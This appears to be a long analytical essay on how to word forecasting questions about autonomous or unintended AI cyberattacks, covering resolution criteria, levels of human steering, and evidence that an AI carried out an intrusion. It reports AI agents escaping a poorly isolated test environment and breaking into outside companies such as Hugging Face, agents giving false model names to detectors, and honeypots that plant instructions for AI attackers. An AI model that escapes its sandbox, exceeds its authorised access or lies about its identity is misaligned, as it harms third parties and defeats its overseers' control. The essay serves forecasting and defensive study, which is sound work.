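Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025, question 34397) asks for a date and uses a different boundary, requiring the AI to get into systems "outside its designated environment". It opened in May 2025 and can stay open until the end of 2049. In June 2025 the community's median was 6 June 2029. Another snapshot, with 14 forecasters, has a median of 10 July 2028, with the middle half of the probability between 30 January 2027 and 15 May 2030. If the Hugging Face intrusion counts, it happened before the start of that range.

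It very likely counts, since the agents had left OpenAI's test environment. One researcher told Scientific American that the environment appeared "not particularly well sandboxed", meaning poorly isolated, so someone could object that it was never really closed. But a gap in the isolation doesn't mean that OpenAI intended the agents to go through it.

The date of the event is harder to determine. It could be May, June or July, depending on whether the earlier episodes with the access tokens and OpenAI's own service also took place outside the "designated environment".

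The phrase hardly works for attacks by criminals. JADEPUFFER's operator sent the agent to attack a particular database. One resolver could say the database was outside the agent's environment because its owner had not let the agent in, while another could say it was inside because the operator had chosen it as the target. The phrase suits an AI that has left the place where its developer put it, and a writer who uses it should say that other attacks do not count.

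### Malware that carries its own model

Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which resolved No, is the most precise of the three existing wordings. It required a chain of three computers, X₁, X₂ and X₃, all running advanced AI software. The AI on X₁ had to install the AI on X₂ against the will of X₂'s owner, and the AI on X₂ then had to do the same to X₃. The AI also had to spread by writing code and running commands, so an ordinary virus with a model attached would not qualify. Overwhelming evidence of such a chain was enough, even if nobody had observed it directly.

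Traders asked in the comments about two cases that the criteria had not clearly covered. The first was a proof of concept at a hacker conference, which the creator ruled out because the owners of the machines would have consented. The second was a set of infected computers that run simple software and send queries to an AI elsewhere. The creator ruled that out too, because the question was meant to cover an AI running on many independent machines, which makes it harder to shut down. He also thought it nearly impossible to distinguish a network of hijacked machines controlled by an AI from one whose human owner had automated it with AI.

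These answers affect how the attacks of 2026 would resolve. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran code on its machines, but the published accounts don't indicate that they installed a copy of their model there, so the intrusion would be a No. The Toronto researchers' worm comes much closer to a Yes. It copied itself across the test network and used the graphics processors of the machines it had taken over for its reasoning, which suggests that the model was running on them. It would still be a No, mainly because the machines belonged to a test. Only the owner's consent separates this proof of concept from self-spreading malware, so a writer who left out the consent condition would be asking about a different event.

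An event can be precisely defined and still go unobserved. In *AI safety forecasting questions*, Sempere gave three stars for importance to a question about whether a model much larger than GPT-4 would send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. He also marked the question as possibly unresolvable, but suggested that a group of forecasters might give estimates on such questions anyway.

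### Why "first" is a poor target

To resolve the question "When will the first autonomous AI cyberattack happen?", the resolver has to compare every candidate with every other. After Anthropic announced what it considered the first in November 2025, The Daily Wire's *Chinese Hackers Hijack U.S. AI In First Autonomous Cyberattack* left the qualification about human involvement out of its headline, while PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that critics were sceptical. Eight months later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called that intrusion "one of the first documented cases" of an agent driving an attack. This wording is easier to defend, but it doesn't give the resolver the single date the question needs.

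A well-chosen event reduces the number of rival claims, but an older case may still come to light. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's production systems. The earliest dates from April, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Christopher Whyte, a cybersecurity expert quoted in VCU News' *Here's how a second major hacking incident is exposing the fragility*, thought the most striking part was that "nobody noticed".

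If a resolver had declared on 21 July that the first unintended break-in took place that month, that answer would have been out of date within about ten days. If the question had opened in June, it could have ended without an answer, as the Facebook question did.

Asking when such an attack will first be *reported* removes part of the problem, since an old incident that surfaces later can't change the date of the first report. But the resolver still has to decide which report qualifies. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) covered reports that people had used an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. Forecasting closed in June 2023 with a median of 5 May 2024, but the question was still unresolved in June 2025.

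### Date, yes-or-no and count versions

A yes-or-no question can avoid the word "first" by asking whether at least one unintended break-in will take place between two dates and become public by a third. The resolver then needs only one qualifying case and doesn't have to work out which case came first. Incidents from before the opening date don't affect the answer.

But such a question soon stops being informative. Once several developers have disclosed break-ins during tests, almost everyone will expect another within a year, and a forecast of 97% helps little with planning. The writer can then narrow the event. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers only companies worth more than $10 billion that suffer damage from an agent their own staff started with no harmful purpose. Traders gave it 21%. Narrowing can also exclude the kind of incident the question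 is about. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is about breaches that no human intended, such as the one at Hugging Face in July. But it requires a "deployed" AI, so that breach may not count, because the model that carried out most of it was an unreleased research model in a test.

A date question gives a fuller picture of expectations, because forecasters spread their probability over many years instead of answering for one deadline. But its answer depends heavily on the earliest qualifying case, so it has all the problems that come with the word "first". Sources can disagree about the date of even a well-documented case. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July, whereas OpenAI's report dates the agents' compromise of Hugging Face's systems from 11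 July. A two-day difference rarely matters in a forecast that runs to 2049, but it could change the answer to a question with a deadline of 10 July.

Once an event has happened several times, it is usually most useful to ask how many times it will happen, because a count measures whether the problem is growing. The writer then needs to define one incident. By the accounts above, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company during a security test. OpenAI's agents also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. That makes three incidents if each developer counts once, five if the Modal account is part of the Hugging Face episode, and six if each victim counts once.

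Counting the entries in a public database doesn't solve this. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that turns news stories into incident entries, partly with AI. On 21 July 2026 it added *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*. On 26 July it added *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, which appears to describe the same episode, and on 28 July *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. A question that counted entries would apparently have recorded that episode three times. In August a single entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, covered several escapes, which the question would have counted as one. The monitor also accepted attacks that defenders had contained before they did any damage.

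### Whether to ask at all

Some of these questions could give a forecaster a reason to attack somebody. Metaculus has a rule against such questions. To apply it, writers are told to imagine stakes high enough that someone would interfere in the real world to change the answer, and to consider whether that interference would be inherently illegal or harmful. Elected volunteers called Community Moderators decide whether to allow exceptions in the public interest. The same guidelines warn against forecasts that could make an event more or less likely. Both rules apply to private questions too.

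A trader might have to do little to make a question resolve Yes. Users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether the site itself would suffer a DDoS attack before the end of 2025. In such an attack, attackers flood a site with traffic until it fails. A verifiable announcement by the hacker was enough for a Yes, so a trader could have bought Yes, launched the attack and supplied the evidence. One user did bet 400 units of play money on Yes, but cited a survey in which most organisations reported dozens of such attacks a month.

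In a real-money market, a trader's motive to carry out the attack depends on the price. At 5 cents a share, $1,000 buys 20,000 shares, which earn a profit of $19,000 if the answer is Yes. At 95 cents, the same stake earns about $53. An order that large might push up the price in a small market, but the danger is still greatest when traders think the attack is unlikely and one person could carry it out. A rule that disqualifies attacks by traders would be hard to enforce because the operator often remains unknown, as in the Spanish and Taiwanese cases.

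This risk depends on the event. An unattended attack is the worst subject for a real-money market, since a trader with a capable agent could launch one. An unintended break-in is harder to cause on purpose, although a trader could give an agent a vague task and wide permissions and hope that it breaks in somewhere. Staff at an AI company might also know of a break-in before the public did and have some say in when to disclose it. A proof of concept carries the least risk, because the obvious way to bring one about is legal research.

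The public-interest case for a question is strongest when forecasts would help defenders or regulators prepare, and a platform without cash prizes for the outcome can make that case more easily than a betting market. Writers can also ask about facts that are already fixed but not yet known, so that no one can bring about a Yes by launching a new attack. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asked whether the agents had taken any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Fourteen forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%.

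## Setting the limit on human involvement

When people call a cyberattack autonomous, they may mean that nobody intended it or that nobody steered the AI during the attack. A criminal who sends an agent to attack a company and leaves it to run alone intended the attack but did not steer it. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, separates "AI cyber accidents" from "AI cyber operations", which people launch on purpose. This distinction covers only intent, because a person might approve every step of a deliberate operation or leave the AI unsupervised. A forecasting question therefore needs separate rules for intent and steering.

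### Intent and steering

| | People steered the agent | No steering reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody intended the intrusion** | The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported | JADEPUFFER; exploit_agent; the Cairn campaign |
| **Nobody intended the intrusion** | None of the incidents covered here | Hugging Face; the break-ins by Claude and Meta models during tests |

The Cairn campaign, named after an open-source AI platform popular with hackers, became public in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that criminals had accidentally left exposed on the internet, which let him watch the criminals work. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), one Chinese-speaking hacker's agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment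 maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and that the models cost about $5,000 to run, or about $50 per successful break-in.

Journalists described the hacker's involvement in three ways. Reuters wrote that the hacker "did almost none of the work". Forlini wrote that the attack needed no further work after the hacker launched the agents, though the article's summary line calls hackers "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that they stand ready to intervene. Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) quotes The Verge as saying that the agents "mostly operated on their own". Under a rule that allows no steering, only Forlini's claim that no further work was needed clearly supports a Yes.

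Cases in the same cell can also differ widely. Anthropic contrasts the espionage campaign with a "vibe hacking" case it had reported a few months earlier, in which people "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both belong in the top left of the grid, although people made only a few decisions per campaign in the espionage case. A question writer who wants to count only one of them has to set a limit on how much human steering is acceptable.

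More incidents now belong in the bottom right of the grid. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* counts four organisations that have reported agents escaping their tests and compromising real third parties. In two of the cases, somebody had carelessly left the test connected to the live internet, but that doesn't mean anyone intended a break-in.

The bottom left is empty, but a case is easy to imagine. An engineer asks an agent to find a missing file and approves each command without reading it, including one that logs in with a stranger's password. The engineer has steered the agent into an intrusion that nobody intended.

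Some incidents can't be placed in the grid yet. The attackers in Taiwan clearly intended to break in, but the published accounts don't establish whether they steered the AI. Just Security also mentions a month-long "Claude-assisted" operation against Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. "Assisted" suggests that people were steering, but a resolver would need more evidence.

### Where people can act

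People can take part in an attack at eight points, and a resolver can check some of them much more easily than others.

| What people may do | What happened in known cases | Can a resolver check it from public reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | OpenAI described its test; nobody outside has seen JADEPUFFER's instructions | Only if somebody publishes or finds the instructions |
| Choose the target | People chose it in the espionage campaign; the agents chose Hugging Face | Often, if "target" means an organisation |
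| Build the tools | People built at least some of them in every case | Yes, but it rarely separates one case from another |
| Launch the agent | People started the agents, though not always to attack anyone | Usually |
| Approve steps | People approved key steps in the espionage campaign | Only if somebody has the logs |
| Correct mistakes | People checked Claude's results; JADEPUFFER's agent fixed its own failed login | Rarely in enough detail |
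| Stop the agent | OpenAI's staff let a test run continue after an alert on 27 June | Only if the operator reports it |
| Use the proceeds | The espionage group apparently passed its access to other teams | Sometimes |

A rule should explicitly allow people to build the tools and launch the agent, or no attack will qualify. But an operator can build so many decisions into the tools that the attack needs no steering after launch. Ordinary computer worms have long spread without guidance because the programmer decided every step in advance. Brandefense gives the example of ransomware that follows a fixed script and uses a language model only to write the first phishing message. It doesn't count this as autonomous, since the model decided none of the later steps. A rule against steering should therefore also require that the AI chose at least some of the steps itself.

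"Target" can mean an organisation or a single machine. In the espionage campaign, people entered the name of the organisation, and Anthropic describes Claude's later movement through the network as "self-directed targeting". A question about whether the AI chose its targets could therefore resolve either way in this case. Brandefense suggests asking whether the operator could have predicted exactly which systems the agent would move to. That would be hard to resolve, because it depends on what a person could have known rather than what they did. It also wouldn't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary worm, since the worm's programmer couldn't have predicted this either.

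Corrections are hard to classify because the same check may or may not count as steering. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, notes that people had to come back into the espionage campaign to check Claude's results. If they tested a stolen password after the agent had finished, they were only using what it had stolen, but if they told the agent that the password was false and it tried another, they were steering. Few public reports are detailed enough to show which happened.

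Almost anyone who runs an agent can stop it, so if the power to stop it counted as steering, hardly any attack would qualify as autonomous. A decision not to stop an agent is harder to classify, but the OpenAI staff who let the test run continue didn't choose any of the agents' later actions. The simplest rule is that letting an agent continue is not steering, unless the agent had asked for permission to take a particular step.

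### Why a percentage needs a denominator

The percentage of an attack that the AI did depends on what the question writer counts, so a threshold such as 85% doesn't set a clear limit on human involvement by itself.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, each of them a single use of a tool, such as running a command. The attack also involves 25 key decisions, such as which company to enter and which data to take. People make 20 of these decisions and the agent makes 5. If each human decision counts as one action, the AI's share of the actions is

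10,000 / (10,000 + 20) ≈ 99.8%

and its share of the key decisions is

5 / 25 = 20%

Both figures are correct. With a threshold of 85%, the question resolves Yes by actions and No by decisions.

Counting actions also makes a clumsy agent look more autonomous. If the agent has to try every command twice, it makes 20,000 calls and its share of the actions rises to 99.9%, even though people do as much as before.

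The number of actions in an attack depends on how they are counted, and so does the human share. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. The security firm CovertSwarm gives a later figure of roughly 17,600 attacker actions, grouped into more than 6,000 clusters. If people had taken 100 further actions during the attack, their share would have been about 0.6% counting single actions, or 1.6% counting 6,000 clusters and treating each human action as its own cluster.

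Anthropic's "80 to 90%" has the same problem. It doesn't look like a share of actions. If a campaign involved 5,000 requests to Claude and six human decisions, the AI's share would be 99.9%. It doesn't match the working times in Anthropic's two examples either, which give Claude about 95 to 97%. It could be a share of decisions. Anthropic estimates four to six human decisions per campaign, which would be 10 to 20% of the total if there were only 20 to 60 decisions in all, but Anthropic doesn't give a total. The figure is probably an overall judgement by its analysts, which is reasonable to publish, but a resolver can't recalculate it.

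Other writers have since drawn different conclusions from the same campaign. A second article in Just Security repeats the 80 to 90% figure and calls the campaign "planned and executed primarily by an AI system", although people had picked the targets and approved the main steps. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the agent "semi-autonomous", which is closer to the facts Anthropic reported.

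Listing the kinds of human decision that disqualify an attack is usually easier than setting a percentage limit on human involvement. A writer who still wants a percentage should specify what to count, over what period, and whose count the resolver must accept.

### A clause about steering

Metaculus question 31330, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, belongs to a series called AI Warning Signs. Its full text appears in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copy of the question, where traders put the probability at 82%. The question resolves Yes if, before 2030, credible sources report that a system based on a language model or something similar has copied itself onto 50 or more devices. At least one of the copies must also copy itself, and no single owner can have nearly all of the devices.

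Under the fine print, the copying "must not rely on continued human control". An AI does not count if it needed an intentional signal from a human operator to continue after its escape or release. It can still count if a victim clicks on a link or if it sends data back to its operator. Intent doesn't matter, so the release may be accidental or deliberate, and both cells on the right of the grid qualify.

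None of the incidents in the grid would resolve the question, because the published accounts don't describe an AI copying itself onto 50 devices. But if a writer borrowed the clause for a question about intrusions, it would cover the Hugging Face break-in and, based on the available accounts, JADEPUFFER and the Cairn campaign. It would probably also cover exploit_agent, at least for the entry into the victim's systems. It would exclude the espionage campaign, because Claude needed approval to continue.

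The clause has some gaps. It covers only signals that the AI *relied on* to continue, so an operator who moved a working agent from one victim to another might not have violated that sentence. A resolver could still exclude the case under the broader phrase about control. It is also unclear what counts as a release. If the Cairn hacker started a new run for each of the 1,200 sites, a resolver could treat each start as a new release or as a signal to continue. Adding money to the account that pays for the models raises the same question. The writer could address both by judging each victim separately and stating that payment is not a signal.

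### A clause about intent

The Manifold question about restricted high-risk systems, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative proposed, has the opposite emphasis. It runs to the end of 2045, and traders gave it 60%. The AI must act "on its own initiative", and its users must not have explicitly told it to break into the systems or obtain the restricted data. "Improve our security" is an acceptable instruction, but "hack this lab's control system" is not. The question also excludes using the AI as a "dumb tool" in a deliberate hacking attempt, for instance by scripting exactly what it should do.

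This clause rules out almost all of the grid's top row. The Cairn hacker set agents to break into particular sites, and the espionage group gave Claude its targets. JADEPUFFER's operator also chose the victim, although outsiders don't know how explicit the instructions were. The break-ins during tests pass the intent clause, but the question's other conditions may exclude them. For example, an official body must treat the event as a serious breach, and the system must be one whose misuse could cause serious harm.

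The condition's heading is "No direct human intent to cause the breach", but the text underneath is about what people explicitly instructed. A person can intend a breach without explicitly ordering one. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to get a company's customer list by morning, fully expecting it to break in but never telling it to.

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* question on scams is better on this point. It is about whether an AI will cheat somebody out of at least $500 without explicit instructions. A person may pressure the AI, for example by telling it to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES", but the scam "must be the AI's idea" and does not count if evidence indicates that a person intended it. A cyber question could use almost the same words, which would exclude the case of the criminal with the customer list if the evidence showed what the criminal had expected.

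A writer also has to say whose intent matters. The title of Manifold's question about AI viruses includes "against user intent". Many readers would take the user to be the person who runs the AI, but Manifold explains that it means the user of the newly infected machine. By that definition, every intrusion is against user intent, including one that a criminal planned in detail.

### When the task itself is hacking

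The hardest case for an intent clause is an agent that someone has told to hack one target but that hacks another. Metaculus question 16014 left this case unclear. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion arose from a test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" (OpenAI, 2026), but Hugging Face was not part of that test.

Experts differed on whether the agent had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far from what OpenAI intended. He said breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

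They don't seem to disagree about the facts. Woodward is talking about the goal, which people set, and Hobbhahn about the means, which they didn't. The means matter more for a forecasting question about break-ins, because the break-in was how the AI pursued the goal. This case would not count if the question excluded any incident where someone told the AI to hack, but it would count if the question excluded only those where someone told the AI to enter *this organisation's* systems.

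The MIT clause gets this right. It refers to an instruction to break into "those systems", and its exclusion for tests covers only fake or fully simulated systems, whereas Hugging Face's servers were real. The scam question would give a different result if adapted to hacking. Its fine print excludes the results of safety testing, including "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An accident inside an AI company may count only if it is unrelated to safety testing. OpenAI says it runs such evaluations to make its models safer, so the adapted question would probably resolve No on the best-documented unintended break-in so far.

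The exclusion stops a researcher from coaxing an AI into misbehaving in a laboratory and claiming a Yes. But a question writer can prevent that by instead excluding only attacks on systems whose owners had agreed to the test. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to one, so the intrusion would still count.

### Published scales of autonomy

A question writer could require "level 4 or above" on one of several existing scales of autonomy instead of drafting a new rule. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5, to separate automation from autonomy. It places the "autonomous" hacking tools of the time, which companies use to test their own defences, at levels 3 to 4 because they still needed human oversight. *CAI Fluency* (2025) has a similar scale, adapted partly from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

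*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) presents a five-level scale for teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Other scales cover AI agents in general. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) summarises one by Cihon and colleagues based on when an agent consults people, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one by Morris and colleagues that runs from tool to agent.

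The espionage campaign is a good test of these scales because Anthropic described the human role in some detail.

| Scale | Levels | Where the espionage campaign might go |
|---|---|---|
| *CAI Fluency* | From 0 (no AI) through 2 (specific tasks under human supervision) and 4 (tactical decisions with significant independence) to 5 (complete independence) | 2, because people supervised; or 4, because Claude made the tactical decisions |
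| *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* | 0 manual; 1 AI advises; 2 AI acts with human approval; 3 people step in only in exceptional cases; 4 "fully autonomous", with minimal human oversight | 2, because key steps needed approval; or 3, because people stepped in so seldom |
| Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Science Automation* | Low: consults people at each step; middle: consults them at the end; high: acts fully autonomously | None fits exactly, because Claude consulted people at a few points along the way |
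| Morris and colleagues, in *Defining AI Agents* | From 1 (a tool for minor tasks, with a person in full control) to 5 (fully autonomous) | Above 1 and below 5 |

Two careful readers could easily choose different levels. *CAI Fluency* adds to the problem by grouping its levels into three bands: 0 to 2 for automation, 2 to 4 for augmentation and 4 to 5 for agency. Levels 2 and 4 each fall into two bands. If a question required an attack in the "agency" band, readers could agree that an attack was level 4 and still dispute whether it qualified.

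The top levels don't mean the same thing either. In the scale for defenders, a "fully autonomous" system still has a little human oversight. In *CAI Fluency*, level 5 is theoretical. *Defining AI Agents*, published in September 2026, after the JADEPUFFER and Hugging Face incidents, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Agents had by then carried out intrusions that nobody steered, but the paper's claim can still be true because complete independence is a much higher standard than one unsteered attack. A question that required "full autonomy" on such a scale could therefore resolve No on every incident in the grid.

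Readers already disagree about simpler labels. The security firms Expel and WatchGuard both relied mainly on Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER. Scholes wrote for Expel that "a human operator still directs" the model. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* described the agent as breaking in and deploying ransomware "without human intervention". The two descriptions are compatible if Expel meant the person who set up the attack and WatchGuard meant what happened afterwards. A resolver asked for a level from 0 to 5 would have to decide, without guidance, whether to count the setup.

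Most of these scales also rate what a system can do or how people normally use it, but a resolver needs to know what happened in a particular attack. Someone may have guided the tool during that attack even if it can run alone.

*Defining AI Agents* cites an argument by Feng and colleagues that autonomy should be measured by how much involvement an agent requests from its user, because tests of ability alone don't show this. The measure is worth borrowing because logs can record whether an agent asked for permission. But an agent's requests are only part of steering, since people can also interrupt an agent that never asked them anything.

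### A clause to start from

The following clause is for a question about attacks that nobody steered, whether or not anyone intended them.

> An AI agent entered the systems of at least one organisation without permission, and chose for itself at least some of the steps it used to get in. From the agent's first action against that organisation to its last, no person steered it by choosing, approving or correcting what it did next. People may build the agent, set its goal, name the organisation, start the agent, pay for it and use what it obtains. Watching the agent, letting it continue or being deceived by it does not count as steering. The question resolves Yes only if a source that has seen the agent's instructions or logs states that nobody steered it.

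For unintended break-ins, the writer would delete "name the organisation" and add two sentences.

> No person instructed or intended the agent to enter that organisation's systems. A case can still qualify if someone instructed the agent to attack other systems, including in a test.

The espionage campaign doesn't qualify because people approved Claude's steps. The Cairn campaign probably qualifies under the version without the addition. Fagerland could watch the hacker's own software, and Reuters reports his view that agents had completed intrusions "from start to finish without human intervention". Other accounts include the word "mostly", but this matters little because the clause requires only one company that the agents entered without help. Google's claim about exploit_agent covers finding a flaw and using it to get in, so that case would qualify only if the writer ended the period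 at the moment of entry.

The Hugging Face intrusion should pass both versions. OpenAI had the logs, and its report describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and taken "without authorization". A strict resolver might still want a plainer statement that nobody steered the agents, so it would help to state in the fine print that equivalent wording is enough.

The last sentence of the main clause is its weak point because it requires proof that something did not happen. JADEPUFFER would fail, however independent its agent was, because Clark saw the commands but not the instructions behind them. The clause will therefore miss some attacks that nobody steered, and forecasters will have to estimate both how often such attacks happen and how often someone sees the attackers' side. Without that sentence, almost every attack by an agent would count as unsteered, because victims rarely see any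 sign of the operator.

Even a source with logs may have only some of them. The Cairn hacker used models from both DeepSeek and Anthropic, according to Forlini, so neither company's records would have covered the whole campaign. A person could have read the output of one model and typed a correction into the other.

A clause that allows no human approvals would disqualify an agent that ran for a week and stopped once to ask whether to continue, if somebody typed "yes". A question writer could allow a few approvals instead, but the resolver would then need an exact count, which sources seldom give. Anthropic's best estimate for the espionage campaign was "perhaps" four to six decisions, so a limit of five would have left the question unresolved. With a limit of zero, one confirmed approval is enough to rule a victim out.

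## Requiring evidence that an AI did it and who was behind it

Before a resolver can decide whether anyone steered an AI agent, somebody has to establish that an agent carried out the actions, rather than a person or an ordinary script. This is a different kind of attribution from naming the person, group or state behind the attack. Evidence for one often does little to establish the other, so a question should specify which kind it requires.

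Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* needs only evidence of who was behind the theft, since a thief who typed every command by hand would count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about infrastructure needed both kinds of evidence, although a formal assessment made with reasonable confidence was enough to establish a state's involvement. Some questions need neither, such as one about how many software flaws Google will count next August that attackers used before the makers knew of them. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The answer to such a question wouldn't show how much of any rise was due to AI.

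A question that formally requires only evidence that an AI did it can still depend in practice on evidence of who was behind it. This happened with Metaculus question 16014 after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Who holds the logs

A provider's logs are the best evidence because they contain both what people typed and what the model did in response. In the espionage campaign, a victim might have seen Claude query a database and copy data, but not the review in between. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a person approved what to take during that review.

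Models that run on the attacker's own machines leave no such logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer never receives the instructions or answers. Hugging Face used the same arrangement for defence. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and noted that none of the attacker's data left its systems. Attackers can keep their activity private in the same way, so a rule that requires confirmation from a provider will miss any attack that relies only on local models. Google's exploit_agent combined local models with hosted ones, so the hosting companies would have had only part of the record.

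Victims' logs show what reached their machines. Hugging Face could see from its logs that the agent system appeared to be built on software for security research, but it could only guess at the model. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither guess was quite right, because OpenAI itself had switched off some safeguards for its test.

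Attackers sometimes expose files that show which AI they used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes how Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, identified both the model (DeepSeek) and the agent software (Hermes Agent) behind one campaign from session logs that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes what appears to be the same campaign. The autonomous phase stalled when the agent could not get past the targets' logins. The attacker then switched to manual attacks, which led to confirmed data theft. A resolver who knew only that an agent had taken part could easily attribute the theft to the agent rather than to the person who carried it out.

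Other recovered files leave open whether an AI carried out the attack. The security company VMRay examined a Russian-language console from a hacking campaign in which the software tagged each entry as the work of a person or an agent. That is unusually direct evidence, but the tags are on notes and playbooks, so they don't establish who ran which command. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, has collected a large set of files that attackers wrote for AI coding tools, often to have the AI write malicious software. Such a file shows that AI helped prepare an attack, but a person may still have carried it out.

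### Speed, comments and the ability to adapt

A convincing case that an AI agent carried out an attack needs evidence that the attacker adapted to what it found and worked faster than a person would. Ordinary scripts are also fast, but they follow fixed steps.

Speed alone mostly shows automation. If Hugging Face's 17,000 events cover the three days of the intrusion, they average about one every 15 seconds. A person couldn't keep that up for three days, but a script could. JADEPUFFER's recovery from a failed login in 31 seconds is better evidence of an AI, because the agent had to work out what had gone wrong.

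Comments in code can show that a model wrote it, but they are weak evidence that a model carried out the attack, because a person may have asked a chatbot for the script and then run it by hand. Malware can also contain instructions for a model to follow. These show that the author meant the program to consult a model, but it may not have done so during an attack.

Timing may help to distinguish an agent working alone from one directed by a person. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes comparing how likely the observed behaviour would be in each case. It predicts that an agent on its own would work continuously, while a person directing one would stop and start, issuing a command and waiting for the result before issuing the next. But the agent in the espionage campaign could work for hours between short human reviews, and a pause in a victim's log looks the same whether a person was reading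 or the model was slow.

Attackers can also change their timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, trained a program to recognise which of 14 models was operating a web browser, and timing was its most useful clue. Random delays between actions made the program much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed examples restored most of the lost accuracy. Some clues aren't available in most intrusions. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) notes that automated mouse clicks last less than 10 milliseconds and human ones about 100 to 120, but a server that receives typed commands has no clicks to measure.

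### Traps for AI agents

Defenders can also look for AI agents using a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put instructions to language models in the server's files, since a model might follow them but a script would not. They also timed the responses, assuming that simple bots can't answer human-like questions and that people can't reply as fast as a model.

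Hidden instructions now work less well, at least for identifying the attacking model. Pasquini and colleagues tested a published instruction for agents to identify themselves. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its true name, and all five models recognised the text as attempted manipulation.

The traps that Pasquini and colleagues designed look like ordinary paperwork. A decoy service offers passwords and keys to any agent that first completes a few steps. The agent must give the name of its model in one step and write a short text in another, such as a record of a planned change. A program then compares the text's wording with samples from known models. The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of hacking task, mostly with three popular agent programs. On two of the traps, the name and wording together identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs. Most of that accuracy came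 from the name, as the wording alone identified the right model in only 36 to 54% of runs.

In about a third of runs, agents gave at least one false name without anyone telling them to, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. The researchers therefore rejected common false names and accepted the first plausible name. A resolver should be equally wary of a report that an attacker "identified itself" as a particular model.

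Deliberate lying reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told six models to give a specific false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the name-based method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The agents' wording still identified the right model in 77% of runs.

Another trap identifies the program that runs the model. For example, it leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records which side ends the connection and when, because each program has its own time limit. The trap identified the correct program out of four in 92% of runs.

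A resolver needs to know how often these tests would mistake a person for an AI, and none of these figures measures that. Every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, so the traps weren't tested on people. The wording test assigns each text to the closest known model, so a person who filled in the form would also be labelled as a model. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that recognised the model family from typed commands in 98% of sessions, but it too chose only among AI models, seven of them, and in a single scenario.

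The rate of false alarms matters most while AI attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people, and that a is the share of intruders that are agents. The chance that a flagged intruder really is an agent is

0.9a / (0.9a + 0.05(1 − a))

About 27% of the detector's alarms are correct if 2% of intruders are AI agents, and about 95% are correct if half are. A question that counts attacks flagged by a detector could therefore count mostly false alarms in its first year and become fairly accurate a few years later as agents become more common, even if the detector doesn't change.

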